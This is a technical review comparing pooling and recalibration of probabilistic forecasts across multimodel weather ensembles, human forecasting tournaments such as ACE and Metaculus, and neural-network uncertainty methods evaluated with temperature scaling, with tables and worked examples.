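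A pool also has more runs than any single model in it, which by itself improves many scores. In *Can probabilistic multi-models really enhance prediction skill?* (2007), an earlier account of the simulation, Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller used a version of the ranked probability skill score that corrects for this benefit. The ranked probability skill score extends the Brier score to ordered categories such as cold, normal and warm.

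### How much of the gain is repair

The equations give the exact gain from pooling, assuming that every model has a very large number of runs. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, such as "above 10°C" and "above 11°C". The skill score used here is the fraction by which a forecast reduces the CRPS compared with always forecasting the normal range for the place and season. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a negative score means the forecast did worse than the normal range.

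For a pool of K equally good models, the equations give

skill = 1 − 2σ + s/K + (1 − 1/K)√(s² + (1 − c)β²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the unpredictable weather, s is the standard deviation of one model's runs around their own average, and c is the correlation between different models' shared errors. The last term grows when the models disagree more. *A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts* (2023) gives a similar identity for forecasts a few weeks ahead: the combination's CRPS is the members' average CRPS minus a term for the differences between them. A weaker model can therefore improve the combination if it differs enough from the rest.

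Suppose σ is 0.6 and s is 0.4, so each model's spread is two-thirds of what it should be. Then α² = 0.64 and β² = 0.20. The best recalibration of a single model multiplies the average of its runs by α²/(α² + β²), or 0.76, and widens the spread from 0.4 to 0.72. The table shows the resulting skill, along with two variations. In one, the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the other, the errors are independent but the signal is weak (σ = 0.9 and s = 0.6, the same ratio as before).

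| Forecast | Strong signal, independent errors | Strong signal, correlated errors | Weak signal, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.200 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| Four models pooled | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.025 |
| One model, recalibrated | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.029 |
| Four models pooled, then recalibrated | 0.363 | 0.318 | 0.062 |
| Perfect knowledge of the signal | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.100 |

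With a strong signal and independent errors, pooling four models raises skill by 0.150. Recalibrating one model raises it by 0.084 without adding any information. Pooling does add information, because averaging the models brings the forecast closer to the signal. The correlation between the average of the runs and the outcome rises from 0.70 for one model to 0.77 for four, whereas multiplying one model's forecasts by a constant cannot change its correlation with the outcome. When both are recalibrated, the pool still leads by 0.078, about half its original advantage.

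In the other two columns, one recalibrated model does as well as the uncorrected pool of four. Correlated errors do not cancel, so extra models help less. When the signal is weak, most of an overconfident model's loss comes from forecasts that are more confident than its skill justifies, which recalibration can correct. The recalibrated pool still does better than the recalibrated single model in both columns, so a tie between an uncorrected pool and a recalibrated model does not show that the extra models contributed nothing.

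In the first column, recalibration raises the single model's score by 0.084 but the pool's by only 0.013, because pooling has already corrected most of the overconfidence. In real seasonal forecasts, combined models also tend to gain less from recalibration than single models do, though the effects vary widely by region and variable. Applying the same recalibration method to both is therefore fair, even if one gains much more.

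### What depends on the simulation's assumptions

In a simulation, the researcher knows the signal and can calculate exactly how far a forecast falls short of it and why. With real weather, researchers observe only one outcome per forecast, never the signal itself. But a simulation cannot show whether real models' errors have the form the researcher assumed. The easyVerification documentation warns users that its simulation is for producing example data, not for studying real forecasts.

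The finding that pooling helps only overconfident models depends on those assumptions. In the equations above, every model has the same signal. Without shared errors, all the models would give the same forecast, and pooling them could not help. If calibrated models had different parts of the signal, combining them could improve the forecast, as with the two forecasters with separate signals in the previous section.

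In a comment on the 2008 paper, Weigel and Bowler (2009) made two revised versions of the simulation. Combining calibrated forecasts can improve skill in the first version but not in the second. For normally distributed quantities, they suggest that the first may suit forecasts of days to about two weeks, while the second may suit seasonal forecasts better.

### Recalibration against combination in seasonal forecasts

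Weigel and colleagues initially doubted that widening a model's spread alone could match the gain from pooling, and the example above supports that doubt. Widening the spread alone raises one model's skill from 0.200 to at most 0.252. Reaching 0.284 also requires moving the average of the runs toward normal, because part of its departure from normal is error.

Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2009), in *Seasonal Ensemble Forecasts*, tested a method they call climate conserving recalibration. It makes both changes, multiplying the average of the runs by one factor and the spread by another. The recalibrated forecasts are reliable and vary from year to year about as much as the actual climate does.

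In their simulation, both recalibration and pooling corrected the overconfidence. Recalibration left resolution (Murphy's term for discrimination) unchanged, but it "dilutes" the signal by shrinking it along with the error. An ideal multimodel, with unlimited models and independent errors, would keep the whole signal and improve resolution. Weigel and colleagues therefore prefer pooling in principle. However, the dilution does not destroy information, since dividing by the shrinkage factor would restore the original average. The recalibrated forecast is more cautious because a single model's output does not separate its error from the signal.

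They then used seasonal temperature and rainfall forecasts from three models in DEMETER, a European project that compared seasonal forecasting systems. The results agreed with the simulation. On average, recalibrated single models could do about as well as the multimodel, particularly where the weather was hard to predict. The result depended on the correlations between the models' errors and on the choice of score.

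In a conference summary of this work, *Weather and seasonal ensemble forecasts* (2008), Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller reported that recalibration corrected the real forecasts' reliability more efficiently than pooling did. Diluting the signal did visible harm in only a few regions with high skill. Recalibration therefore does better on a score that heavily penalises miscalibration, while pooling does better on one that mainly rewards discrimination.

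Weigel and colleagues concluded that neither method is better in general and that pooling first and then recalibrating may work best. Pooling models that had already been recalibrated brought little benefit in the seasonal forecasts. This is partly because the average of different calibrated forecasts is underconfident, by the theorem in the previous section. In the example with independent errors and a strong signal, recalibrating four models and then pooling them gives a skill of 0.342, compared with 0.363 for pooling first. But 0.342 is still well above the 0.284 of one recalibrated model, so the theorem alone does not explain why the benefit was so small in practice. Correlated errors are a likely reason, because pooling improves forecasts less when the models have similar errors.

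### Recalibrated ECMWF forecasts against the TIGGE multimodel

Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues (2012) made a similar comparison for forecasts up to 15 days ahead in *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts*. They used nine systems from TIGGE, an archive of ensemble forecasts from weather centres around the world. The best system came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), where most of the researchers worked. They concentrated on the winter of 2008–09 outside the tropics and measured skill with the CRPS.

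Pooling all nine systems beat ECMWF alone only for the first two or three days. Pooling just the best four, from Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and ECMWF, gave better temperature forecasts than any of them alone at all lead times. (A forecast's lead time is how far ahead it looks.)

Hagedorn and colleagues recalibrated ECMWF's forecasts using reforecasts, which are forecasts for past dates made with the current model. For each forecast, they had 90 earlier examples from the same time of year, covering 18 years. They fitted a regression that corrected the average and the spread, then averaged the result with a simpler correction based on the model's errors over the previous 30 days.

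The recalibrated ECMWF forecasts matched the four-model pool for temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, where air pressure is 850 hectopascals. For temperature two metres above the ground, they were as good as the pool and often better, especially at long lead times. The other three models combined matched ECMWF's two-metre forecasts with only the 30-day correction, but did not match the recalibrated forecasts.

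The data used to check the forecasts came from ECMWF's own reconstruction of past weather, which could have favoured ECMWF. Hagedorn and colleagues repeated the ground-level comparison using an American reconstruction and measurements from 250 European weather stations. The recalibrated forecasts again did at least as well as the pool.

Pooling and recalibration improved the ground-level forecasts in different ways. Pooling mainly widened the spread, which closely matched the size of the pool's errors for the first six days. Recalibration helped mostly by moving the forecasts' average closer to the observed temperature, and their spread was still too narrow. The pool's spread may even have been too wide, because the measured errors include the uncertainty in the observed temperatures, which is about 1°C. With that uncertainty, an ensemble with a correct spread of 1°C should appear to have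 an error of about 1.4°C.

The recalibration also did more than a recalibration map does, because it varied by location and lead time and used recent errors. It could, for example, correct the model's consistent errors in a mountain valley. Hagedorn and colleagues also found a larger area under the ROC curve, which an order-preserving map applied to all the forecasts could not have produced. Part of the single model's improvement therefore came from new information about local conditions, so its tie with the pool does not show that pooling had only corrected the single model's spread.

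The comparison was also uneven. Only ECMWF had reforecasts, and the pool received a 30-day correction for ground-level temperature but none for temperature higher up. Hagedorn and colleagues suggested comparing recalibrated multimodels with recalibrated single models once other centres produced reforecasts. That comparison would come closer to measuring what the extra models add.

ECMWF's forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five kilometres up, already had a spread that matched their errors well and an average with little systematic error. Recalibrating them made no detectable difference, and pooling made none until days 14 and 15. This suggests that much of the pool's advantage in temperature came from correcting errors that ECMWF could have corrected on its own. However, the pool gave every run equal weight, so the weaker models' errors could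 have hidden some useful information.

### How much past data a fair comparison needs

Recalibration needs enough past forecasts to estimate its factors. ECMWF could produce its reforecasts with about 13% of the computing needed to run its real-time ensemble, but each year adds only one winter to a seasonal model's record. Short records also limit a related method, which gives better models more weight in a pool. Weigel found that these fitted weights beat equal weights with 40 years of past forecasts from two seasonal models, but did worse with fewer than 20 years.

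The amount of data used to fit the single model can also change how valuable pooling appears. *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* (2016) compared simulated multimodels with the best single model using the log score. When all the systems were fitted on a small archive of past forecasts, the multimodels usually scored better. When the single model was fitted on a large archive instead, their advantage shrank, and at longer lead times they sometimes scored worse.

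## Human forecasting tournaments re-examined

Forecasting tournaments ask people to give probabilities for political and economic events. Organisers can recalibrate these forecasts using only the questions that have already resolved, often a few hundred or fewer, whereas weather centres can rerun a model on decades of past dates. Much of the evidence on extremizing human forecasts comes from one tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded in the early 2010s. Research teams competed to produce the most accurate pooled forecasts, and the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, extremized its averaged forecasts.

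The usual baseline in this research is the simple average of everyone's probabilities. Such averages tend to be underconfident, so almost any method that pushes them toward 0 or 1 can look like a better way of combining forecasts.

### Recalibrating before or after averaging

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The log-odds pool had a better Brier score than the average probability or the median, and extremizing it gave the best score of any method they tried. The extremized pool also beat a linear pool recalibrated with a flexible curve, so its lead was not simply due to the other methods having no correction.

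The data were much less informative about how far to extremize. The best multiplier lay somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. A pooled forecast of 70% becomes 73% at the lower end of that range and 97% at the upper end.

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, review this research, including a 2014 study by Turner and colleagues that lets us separate rescaling from pooling. Turner and colleagues used forecasts that 1,401 volunteers had made on 176 yes-or-no questions on the website of another ACE project. They corrected the forecasts with a recalibration map that stretches and shifts log-odds, as Platt scaling does. They varied whether the correction came before or after averaging, and whether they averaged probabilities or log-odds. Each time, they fitted the map on 90% of the questions and scored it on the other 10%, rotating until they had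 scored every question.

| Method | Brier score | Improvement on simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of probabilities | about 0.153 | |
| Average probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate, then average probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate, then average log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Recalibrate each person separately, then average probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
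| Recalibrate each person separately, then average log-odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

Most of the 26.7% improvement comes from recalibration. Recalibrating the simple average uses no information except the average itself, and it gives a 21.9% improvement, about four-fifths of the total. The remaining 0.008 is the difference between a recalibrated log-odds pool and a recalibrated linear pool. That difference may well be real, since the log-odds version did better on most individual questions. But 176 questions is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the 21.9% improvement runs from 8.8% to 35.4%.

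Turner and colleagues concluded that when averaging log-odds, recalibrating first works better than recalibrating afterwards. But the order makes no difference if the same map turns each person's log-odds z into az + b. Either way, the result is a times the average z, plus b. The advantage of their best simple model therefore comes from averaging log-odds, not from correcting the forecasts before averaging.

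The fitted map extremized forecasts slightly, with a slope of 1.16, but it also lowered their log-odds by 0.70. It turned a pooled forecast of 50% into 33%, 20% into 9% and 80% into 71%. Ordinary extremizing would have raised the 80% forecast. The questions all asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and usually it did not, so the forecasters' main shared bias was expecting too much change.

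That bias may depend on how the organisers choose and word their questions. A map that lowers most forecasts would do badly on questions where the answer was usually yes. The rotating test could not reveal this problem, because the fitting and test questions came from the same collection.

Giving each forecaster a separate map could add information by identifying whose confidence is informative. But it lowered the Brier score by only 0.002 when log-odds were averaged, and it did worse than the common map on 131 of the 176 questions. Some forecasters had answered only one question, which is far too little to fit a personal correction.

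Other groups of forecasters need different corrections. Han and Budescu report that researchers using Good Judgment Project data usually found a best multiplier above 1, but sometimes below 1, and that experts' forecasts needed less extremizing than non-experts'. They also calculated which multiplier would have given the best score for each forecast of inflation, economic growth and unemployment that experts gave the European Central Bank between 2001 and 2017. The median was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment, so the typical inflation or unemployment forecast would have scored better if it had been less bold.

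This is weak evidence about calibration, because a multiplier chosen after a single outcome depends heavily on luck. A forecast that turned out to be right will look too cautious, however little justification the expert had for it. The mean multipliers are all above 5 because a minority of forecasts would have gained from enormous extremizing. The survey also covers individual experts rather than pools, and a pool can be underconfident even if its members are not.

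### Prediction markets against polls

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. A prediction poll asks people for their probabilities and pools the answers. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 study by Atanasov and colleagues at the Good Judgment Project, compared the two in a randomised experiment. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. Some traded in a market, while others gave probabilities alone or in teams. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

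In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The researchers then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the pooled forecasts. With these changes, the team polls beat the markets, especially early in questions that stayed open for a long time. *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov's article in Scientific American, reports that the polls had 10–20% less error than the markets.

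The ranking of markets and team polls thus depended on how the researchers processed the polls. They weighted forecasts by recency and track record and recalibrated them all at once, so the reversal does not show how much recalibration contributed. Recency and track records add information about which forecasts to trust, while recalibration only rescales the probabilities.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) added similar changes one at a time. In the third year of the tournament, 535 people trading in a prediction market had to state their own probability before each order, so the same people, looking at the same screen, produced both the prices and the stated beliefs. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no questions. The paper's Brier scores are twice the usual size because they add the squared errors for "yes" and "no".

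| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on accurate forecasters | 0.217 |
| The same, then extremized with a multiplier of 2 | 0.210 |

Stated beliefs became more accurate than the market price before any extremizing. Extremizing contributed 0.007 of the total improvement of 0.073, or about a tenth. It did not improve the market price, so the lack of this correction does not explain why the market did worse. The researchers had also set the method's parameters using earlier data, which avoids choosing a multiplier in hindsight.

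The final lead of 0.017 could still be due to chance (p = 0.15). A simple average of prices and beliefs also scored 0.210, but its lead over prices alone was statistically significant (p = 0.004) because it differed from prices more consistently.

Weighting may change the scale too. Dana and colleagues gave forecasters weights between 0.1 and 1 according to their past accuracy, then raised them to the fourth power, so the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. A pool dominated by a few people is likely to be bolder than an average over everyone. They also split the Brier score into miscalibration and discrimination, separately for the first and second halves of each question's life. This split gives a better idea of what would remain after recalibration. The last column below subtracts the miscalibration term.

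| | Brier score | Miscalibration | Brier score without miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First half** | | | |
| Market price | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0.250 |
| Beliefs, full method | 0.232 | 0.014 | 0.218 |
| Average of the two | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.232 |
| **Second half** | | | |
| Market price | 0.185 | 0.019 | 0.166 |
| Beliefs, full method | 0.191 | 0.031 | 0.160 |
| Average of the two | 0.181 | 0.014 | 0.167 |

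Removing miscalibration shrinks the beliefs' lead over prices in the first half only from 0.039 to 0.032, so most of that lead came from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. In the second half, prices have the better score, but beliefs score better once miscalibration is removed. The beliefs were slightly overconfident by then, probably because people knew more as the deadline approached and their average no longer needed a multiplier as large as 2. The combined forecast's lead over prices in the second half also disappears without miscalibration. These second-half differences are small for 113 questions, and estimates of miscalibration from so few outcomes are noisy, so the first-half result is more reliable.

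### Bias, information and noise

Training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams and selecting the best performers all improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues asked whether these methods made forecasters better informed or only reduced their errors.

Their model builds on the partial-information account, in which each forecaster sees some of the evidence and an event happens if all the evidence adds up to a positive total. They add two kinds of error to what the forecaster sees. Bias pushes a person's forecasts in the same direction on every question. Noise varies unpredictably from question to question and is unrelated to the outcome. Forecasters are unaware of both errors and treat their impressions as pure information. A forecaster with no bias or noise is therefore calibrated, even if they know very little.

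The analysis found that noise reduction consistently contributed to the success of all three methods. This matters because recalibration affects bias, information and noise differently. A recalibration map can completely remove a bias that shifts every forecast by the same amount on the model's scale, but it cannot supply missing information. Noise makes forecasts too extreme and also puts questions in the wrong order, and a map can correct only the first of these effects.

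Suppose a forecaster sees half the evidence and the base rate is 50%. Under the model, their expected Brier score is 0.167 without noise. If noise increases the variance of what they see by half, the score worsens to 0.205. The best recalibration, which would turn their 80% forecasts into 69%, improves it only to 0.196, recovering about a quarter of the loss. The recalibrated forecaster does as well as a noise-free one who sees a third of the evidence.

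Training that reduces noise therefore improves an individual's discrimination as well as their calibration, and most of that gain should survive recalibration. The benefit to a large crowd may be smaller, because averaging many people's forecasts cancels independent noise and may already remove much of what the training would.

### A scoring rule that rewarded extremizing

All this assumes that the score is proper. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) showed in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the score used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was improper. The site calculates a Brier score for each day and averages it over the days the question was open, so a question that closes after two weeks counts as much as one that runs for a year. Many questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline, and they close early if it does.

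Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the first two weeks. If it does not happen then, it never will, and the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster says p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. The expected score is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The forecaster's error counts in full if the event happens, but is averaged with fifty weeks of perfect forecasts if it does not. The forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected score by setting the forecast p to 74%, despite believing the chance is 10%.

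The same flaw can reward extremizing. In another of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. Reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.168, while reporting 75% gives a better (lower) score of 0.150. Under the ordinary Brier score, 60% would do better, scoring 0.240 against 0.2625 for 75%. In a further example of theirs, the chance of an event declines over several days. Raising the higher probabilities (68% to 75%, for example) and lowering the lower ones (25% to 20%) improves the flawed score from 0.193 to 0.182 but worsens a corrected one from 0.154 to 0.160.

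The flaw mainly rewards higher probabilities for events that would close a question early, so it does not reward all extremizing. In the 10% example, extremizing the forecast to 5% would worsen the flawed score from 0.081 to 0.090. Extremizing benefits from the flaw mostly when forecasts are above 50%, and many tournament forecasts are well below that.

Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. Its researchers had raised it with IARPA during ACE, but the other participants voted against changing the rule. The company's internal platform for superforecasters uses a proper score. A simple fix is to weight each day by its share of the question's full scheduled length, so that a question closing after two weeks of a possible year counts for only two weeks.

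Sempere and Lawsen estimated that exploiting the rule could have given an advantage of 10–20%. Because the Good Judgment Project reported that its superforecasters' median forecasts were 35–72% more accurate than those of any other research team, they concluded that the project would probably have won anyway. They also worried that a team searching hard for the best pooling algorithm would find patterns that improved the flawed score at the expense of accuracy. They were unsure how much this affected the findings on extremizing, but guessed that the effect was small.

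An analyst who fits a multiplier to past results can exploit a flawed scoring rule without meaning to. The multiplier with the best past score will pick up any reward the rule gives for distortion, and testing it on new questions with the same rule will not expose the problem. Dana and colleagues also give every question equal weight in their scores, however long the question stayed open. They note that traders had a reason to overestimate the probability of events that would close a question early, and that this seemed to affect prices and stated beliefs about equally.

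### The dispute over pooling Metaculus forecasts

In 2021, forecasters argued online about which pooling rule to use by default. One side recommended the log-odds pool, often with extremizing, and cited the results of Satopää, Baron and colleagues. *Average probabilities, not log odds* took the other side. It considers two experts, one who gives an event a 10% chance and one who gives it a 1% chance, with no reason to trust either more. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while the log-odds pool gives 3.2%.

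Participants tested the rules on resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The first test covered 847 yes-or-no questions, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. The log-odds pool beat the average probability. Multiplying the pool's log-odds by 2.5 improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386.

Critics argued that the log-odds pool led because it usually gives more extreme forecasts than the average probability, and the crowds in these tests had been underconfident. One critic predicted that the lead would vanish if each pool were given its best multiplier. A later test on 899 questions made that comparison, weighting recent forecasts more heavily in every pool.

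| Pool | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average probability, log-odds multiplied by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Log-odds pool, multiplied by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |

The critic was mostly right. Before extremizing, the log-odds pool led by 0.006 on the Brier score and 0.022 on the log score. Extremizing each pool with its own fitted multiplier cut the leads to 0.001 and 0.005. So about four-fifths of the apparent advantage of averaging log-odds came from a difference in how extreme the pooled forecasts were. The small remaining lead may be a real benefit, perhaps on questions where a few people gave extreme forecasts. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily made a bigger difference than the choice of pool, improving the average probability's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122.

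The participants chose the multipliers of 1.55 and 1.60 after seeing the outcomes. A fixed multiplier of about √3, which needs no fitting, did just as well, with a Brier score of 0.111. This rebutted the objection that extremizing only worked because analysts tuned it to the data, but not the objection that the crowd might no longer be underconfident.

The Metaculus community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% from 2020 onwards, by the site's measure. The participant who pointed this out suggested that forecasters had become more skilled or more numerous. Metaculus also shows people the community's forecast before they make their own. Their forecasts therefore share a lot of information, which weakens the case for extremizing.

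A supporter of extremizing replied that a multiplier of 1.5 also improved the scores on the most recent questions, including the last 330. The critic answered that some multiplier will always improve past forecasts unless they are perfectly calibrated, so a good result in hindsight is weak evidence about what to do next.

They then discussed a fairer test, which chooses the multiplier that would have worked best on the last 100 resolved questions and applies it to later ones. The supporter gave this method about a 70% chance of beating the plain log-odds pool over the next 100 questions. When the critic ran it on past data, it did only marginally better than the plain log-odds pool and the median over roughly the last 200 questions. The critic was not persuaded and offered to bet against it at the supporter's odds.

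A multiplier that improves forecasts in one period can worsen them by as much in the next. Suppose a crowd knows enough to justify forecasts of 80% and 20% but reports 72% and 28%. Multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 corrects the forecasts and improves the Brier score by about 0.006. If the crowd later learns to report 80% and 20%, the same multiplier turns them into 89% and 11% and worsens the score by about 0.008. An analyst who pooled both periods and fitted one multiplier would find a moderate value that looked useful on average but was too small for the first period and too large for the second.

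## Neural-network uncertainty methods compared before and after temperature scaling

Unlike forecasting tournaments, image benchmarks provide plenty of outcomes for recalibrating every method, because researchers already have the correct labels for thousands of test images. They usually recalibrate neural networks by temperature scaling.

An image classifier gives a probability to every possible label. Researchers have proposed many ways of making these probabilities better reflect the network's uncertainty, including four common ones:

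- A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities.
- Dropout switches off random parts of one network, repeats this many times and averages the results.
- Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then averages predictions over random draws from those ranges.
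- Test-time augmentation gives the network several altered copies of the same image, such as crops and mirror images, and averages the predictions.

All four methods average predictions. As with pooling in weather forecasting, averaging can change both how confident the predictions are and how much information they contain.

### A reversal on ImageNet

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argued that researchers must temperature-scale all methods before comparing them. They tested ensembling methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. To build large ensembles, they trained 128 copies of each of four network designs on each CIFAR dataset, and 50 copies of one design, ResNet50, on ImageNet.

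Researchers often score a network's probabilities without adjusting them, which means using a temperature of 1. The best temperature for new images may be quite different, and it varies between methods. Ashukha and colleagues warn that comparing log scores without tuning the temperature can produce an arbitrary ranking. They found that the order of the methods, including which came first, could change with the temperature.

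The clearest case was test-time augmentation on ImageNet. Each network in a deep ensemble received a different random crop of the image, so augmentation required no extra computation. Before temperature scaling, augmentation made the ensembles more accurate but worsened their log scores. After scaling, sufficiently large ensembles had better log scores with augmentation than without it. The table gives log scores after scaling (lower is better).

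| Method on ImageNet | 5 predictions averaged | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.823 | 0.805 | 0.788 |
| Deep ensemble with augmentation | 0.855 | 0.793 | 0.739 |
| One network | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| One network with augmentation | 0.900 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| Variational inference | 0.927 | 0.923 | 0.920 |
| Variational inference with augmentation | 0.905 | 0.851 | 0.805 |

With 50 networks, augmentation cut the error rate from 20.6% to 19.4%, so it improved accuracy as well as the probabilities. With five networks, augmentation still hurt after scaling. A random crop can cut out part of the object, and five crops may be too few to make up for that.

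Ashukha and colleagues traced the miscalibration to the extreme random crops that are standard for ImageNet. Averaging predictions from very different crops probably made the ensemble underconfident. Milder crops avoided the problem, but the team notes that extreme crops can give much better results after temperature scaling. A researcher who chose crops by the log score before scaling could therefore pick the worse option.

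### Calibrated log-likelihood and test-time cross-validation

Ashukha and colleagues proposed comparing methods by their calibrated log-likelihood, the log-likelihood at each method's best temperature. The log-likelihood is the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. Fitting the temperature requires labelled images, but the CIFAR datasets come with only a training set and a test set. Holding back some training images would leave the networks with less training data than those in other studies. Reserving part of the test set avoids that but makes the score noisier, because fewer images remain for scoring.

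Their solution, test-time cross-validation, uses every test image for both purposes, but never at the same time:

1. Split the test set at random into two equal halves.
2. Find the temperature that gives the method its best log score on the first half.
3. Score the second half at that temperature.
4. Swap the halves, fitting the temperature on the second and scoring the first.
5. Repeat with new random splits, five in all, and average the scores.

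Each method gets its own temperature, and each image is scored with a temperature chosen without using that image. The same procedure works for the Brier score. Repeating the splits reduces the noise from any one division of the images, but not the noise from having a single test set.

Berta and colleagues later gave this kind of score a theoretical basis by proving that, for any number of classes, the loss left after the best possible recalibration is exactly the refinement error. Nobody can find that recalibration from a finite sample, and temperature scaling may leave some miscalibration, in which case the score after scaling overstates the refinement error.

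They also describe a simple case in which temperature scaling removes all the miscalibration. It has two equally common classes, features whose normal distributions differ between the classes only in their mean, and a network whose raw output is a weighted sum of those features. If one class is more common, the correction also needs a shift, like the one in Platt scaling. A method that consistently favours one class could therefore still score worse than it should after temperature scaling.

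### How much of the Bayesian advantage remained

Variational inference is a Bayesian method, so it treats the network's weights as uncertain instead of assigning each a single value. Ashukha and colleagues tested several other Bayesian methods. K-FAC Laplace estimates the uncertainty from how quickly the training loss rises around the final weights, and SWAG estimates it from how the weights move late in training. Many researchers also interpret dropout as an approximate Bayesian method.

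These methods often looked clearly better than an ordinary network before scaling, but scaling made the differences much smaller. After scaling, an ordinary network matched dropout, variational inference and K-FAC Laplace in most cases on three of the four network designs tested on CIFAR. The next table gives log scores on CIFAR-10 after scaling, with ten predictions averaged for every method except the ordinary network. Ashukha and colleagues did not use dropout with the two ResNets.

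| Method on CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | ResNet110 | ResNet164 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Dropout | 0.224 | | | 0.119 |
| Variational inference | 0.184 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.127 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 0.201 | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| SWAG | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.148 | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.095 |

Much of the apparent advantage of dropout, variational inference and K-FAC Laplace therefore came from better-scaled probabilities, which an ordinary network could also get by fitting a single temperature. On VGG16, however, variational inference and K-FAC Laplace kept a clear lead over the ordinary network after scaling. SWAG and deep ensembles kept their lead on all four network designs. Scaling also moved deep ensembles into first place on CIFAR-100 for VGG16 and WideResNet.

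Ashukha and colleagues compared the remaining gains by how many independently trained networks would give the same calibrated log-likelihood. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, averaging 100 dropout predictions matched 1.1 networks. Variational inference matched 2.6, and snapshot ensembles, which save a network at several points during one long training run, matched 34. On ImageNet, with 50 predictions each, snapshot ensembles matched 4.2 networks, variational inference 1.2 and K-FAC Laplace 1.0.

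Across methods, the correlation between log score and accuracy was above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 afterwards. Once every method has a suitable temperature, a better log score therefore often reflects little more than higher accuracy on the images.

### Why error-detection scores are hard to compare

Researchers also test whether a network's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, usually with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Ashukha and colleagues warn against using AUC to compare networks on this task, even though it depends only on the order of the confidences and so may seem to avoid the temperature problem. Each network makes different errors, so each AUC measures performance on a different problem.

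Suppose an older network answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It is 90% confident in all 80 right answers and in ten of the wrong ones, and 55% confident in the other ten wrong ones. Its AUC for detecting errors is 0.75. A newer network gives the same answers, except that it gets the ten 55%-confidence questions right, and it is 90% confident in every answer. Its AUC is therefore 0.5. The newer network is more accurate and has a better Brier score (0.090 against 0.119), and its AUC is lower only because it no longer makes the errors that were easy to detect.

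Ashukha and colleagues recommend accuracy–rejection curves, which show a network's accuracy on the remaining questions after it withholds a given share of its answers, starting with the least confident. In the example, the newer network leads by 90% to 80% with no answers withheld, and by 90% to 89% when each network withholds ten. Withholding all answers below a fixed confidence, such as 80%, would bring back the temperature problem, because networks with different temperatures would withhold different numbers of answers. AUC remains a fair comparison for detecting images from outside the training categories, because the images to detect are the same for every network.

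Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, compared uncertainty estimates from dropout and test-time augmentation for a network that labels every pixel in retinal photographs to find blood vessels. The AUC for detecting mislabeled pixels was 0.722 for dropout and 0.881 for augmentation. Temperature scaling left both values unchanged and slightly worsened the expected calibration error (ECE), which rose from about 3.5% for both methods to 4.3% for dropout and 3.9% for augmentation. Maganti had only four images for fitting the temperature and choosing thresholds, and both methods were already well calibrated before scaling.

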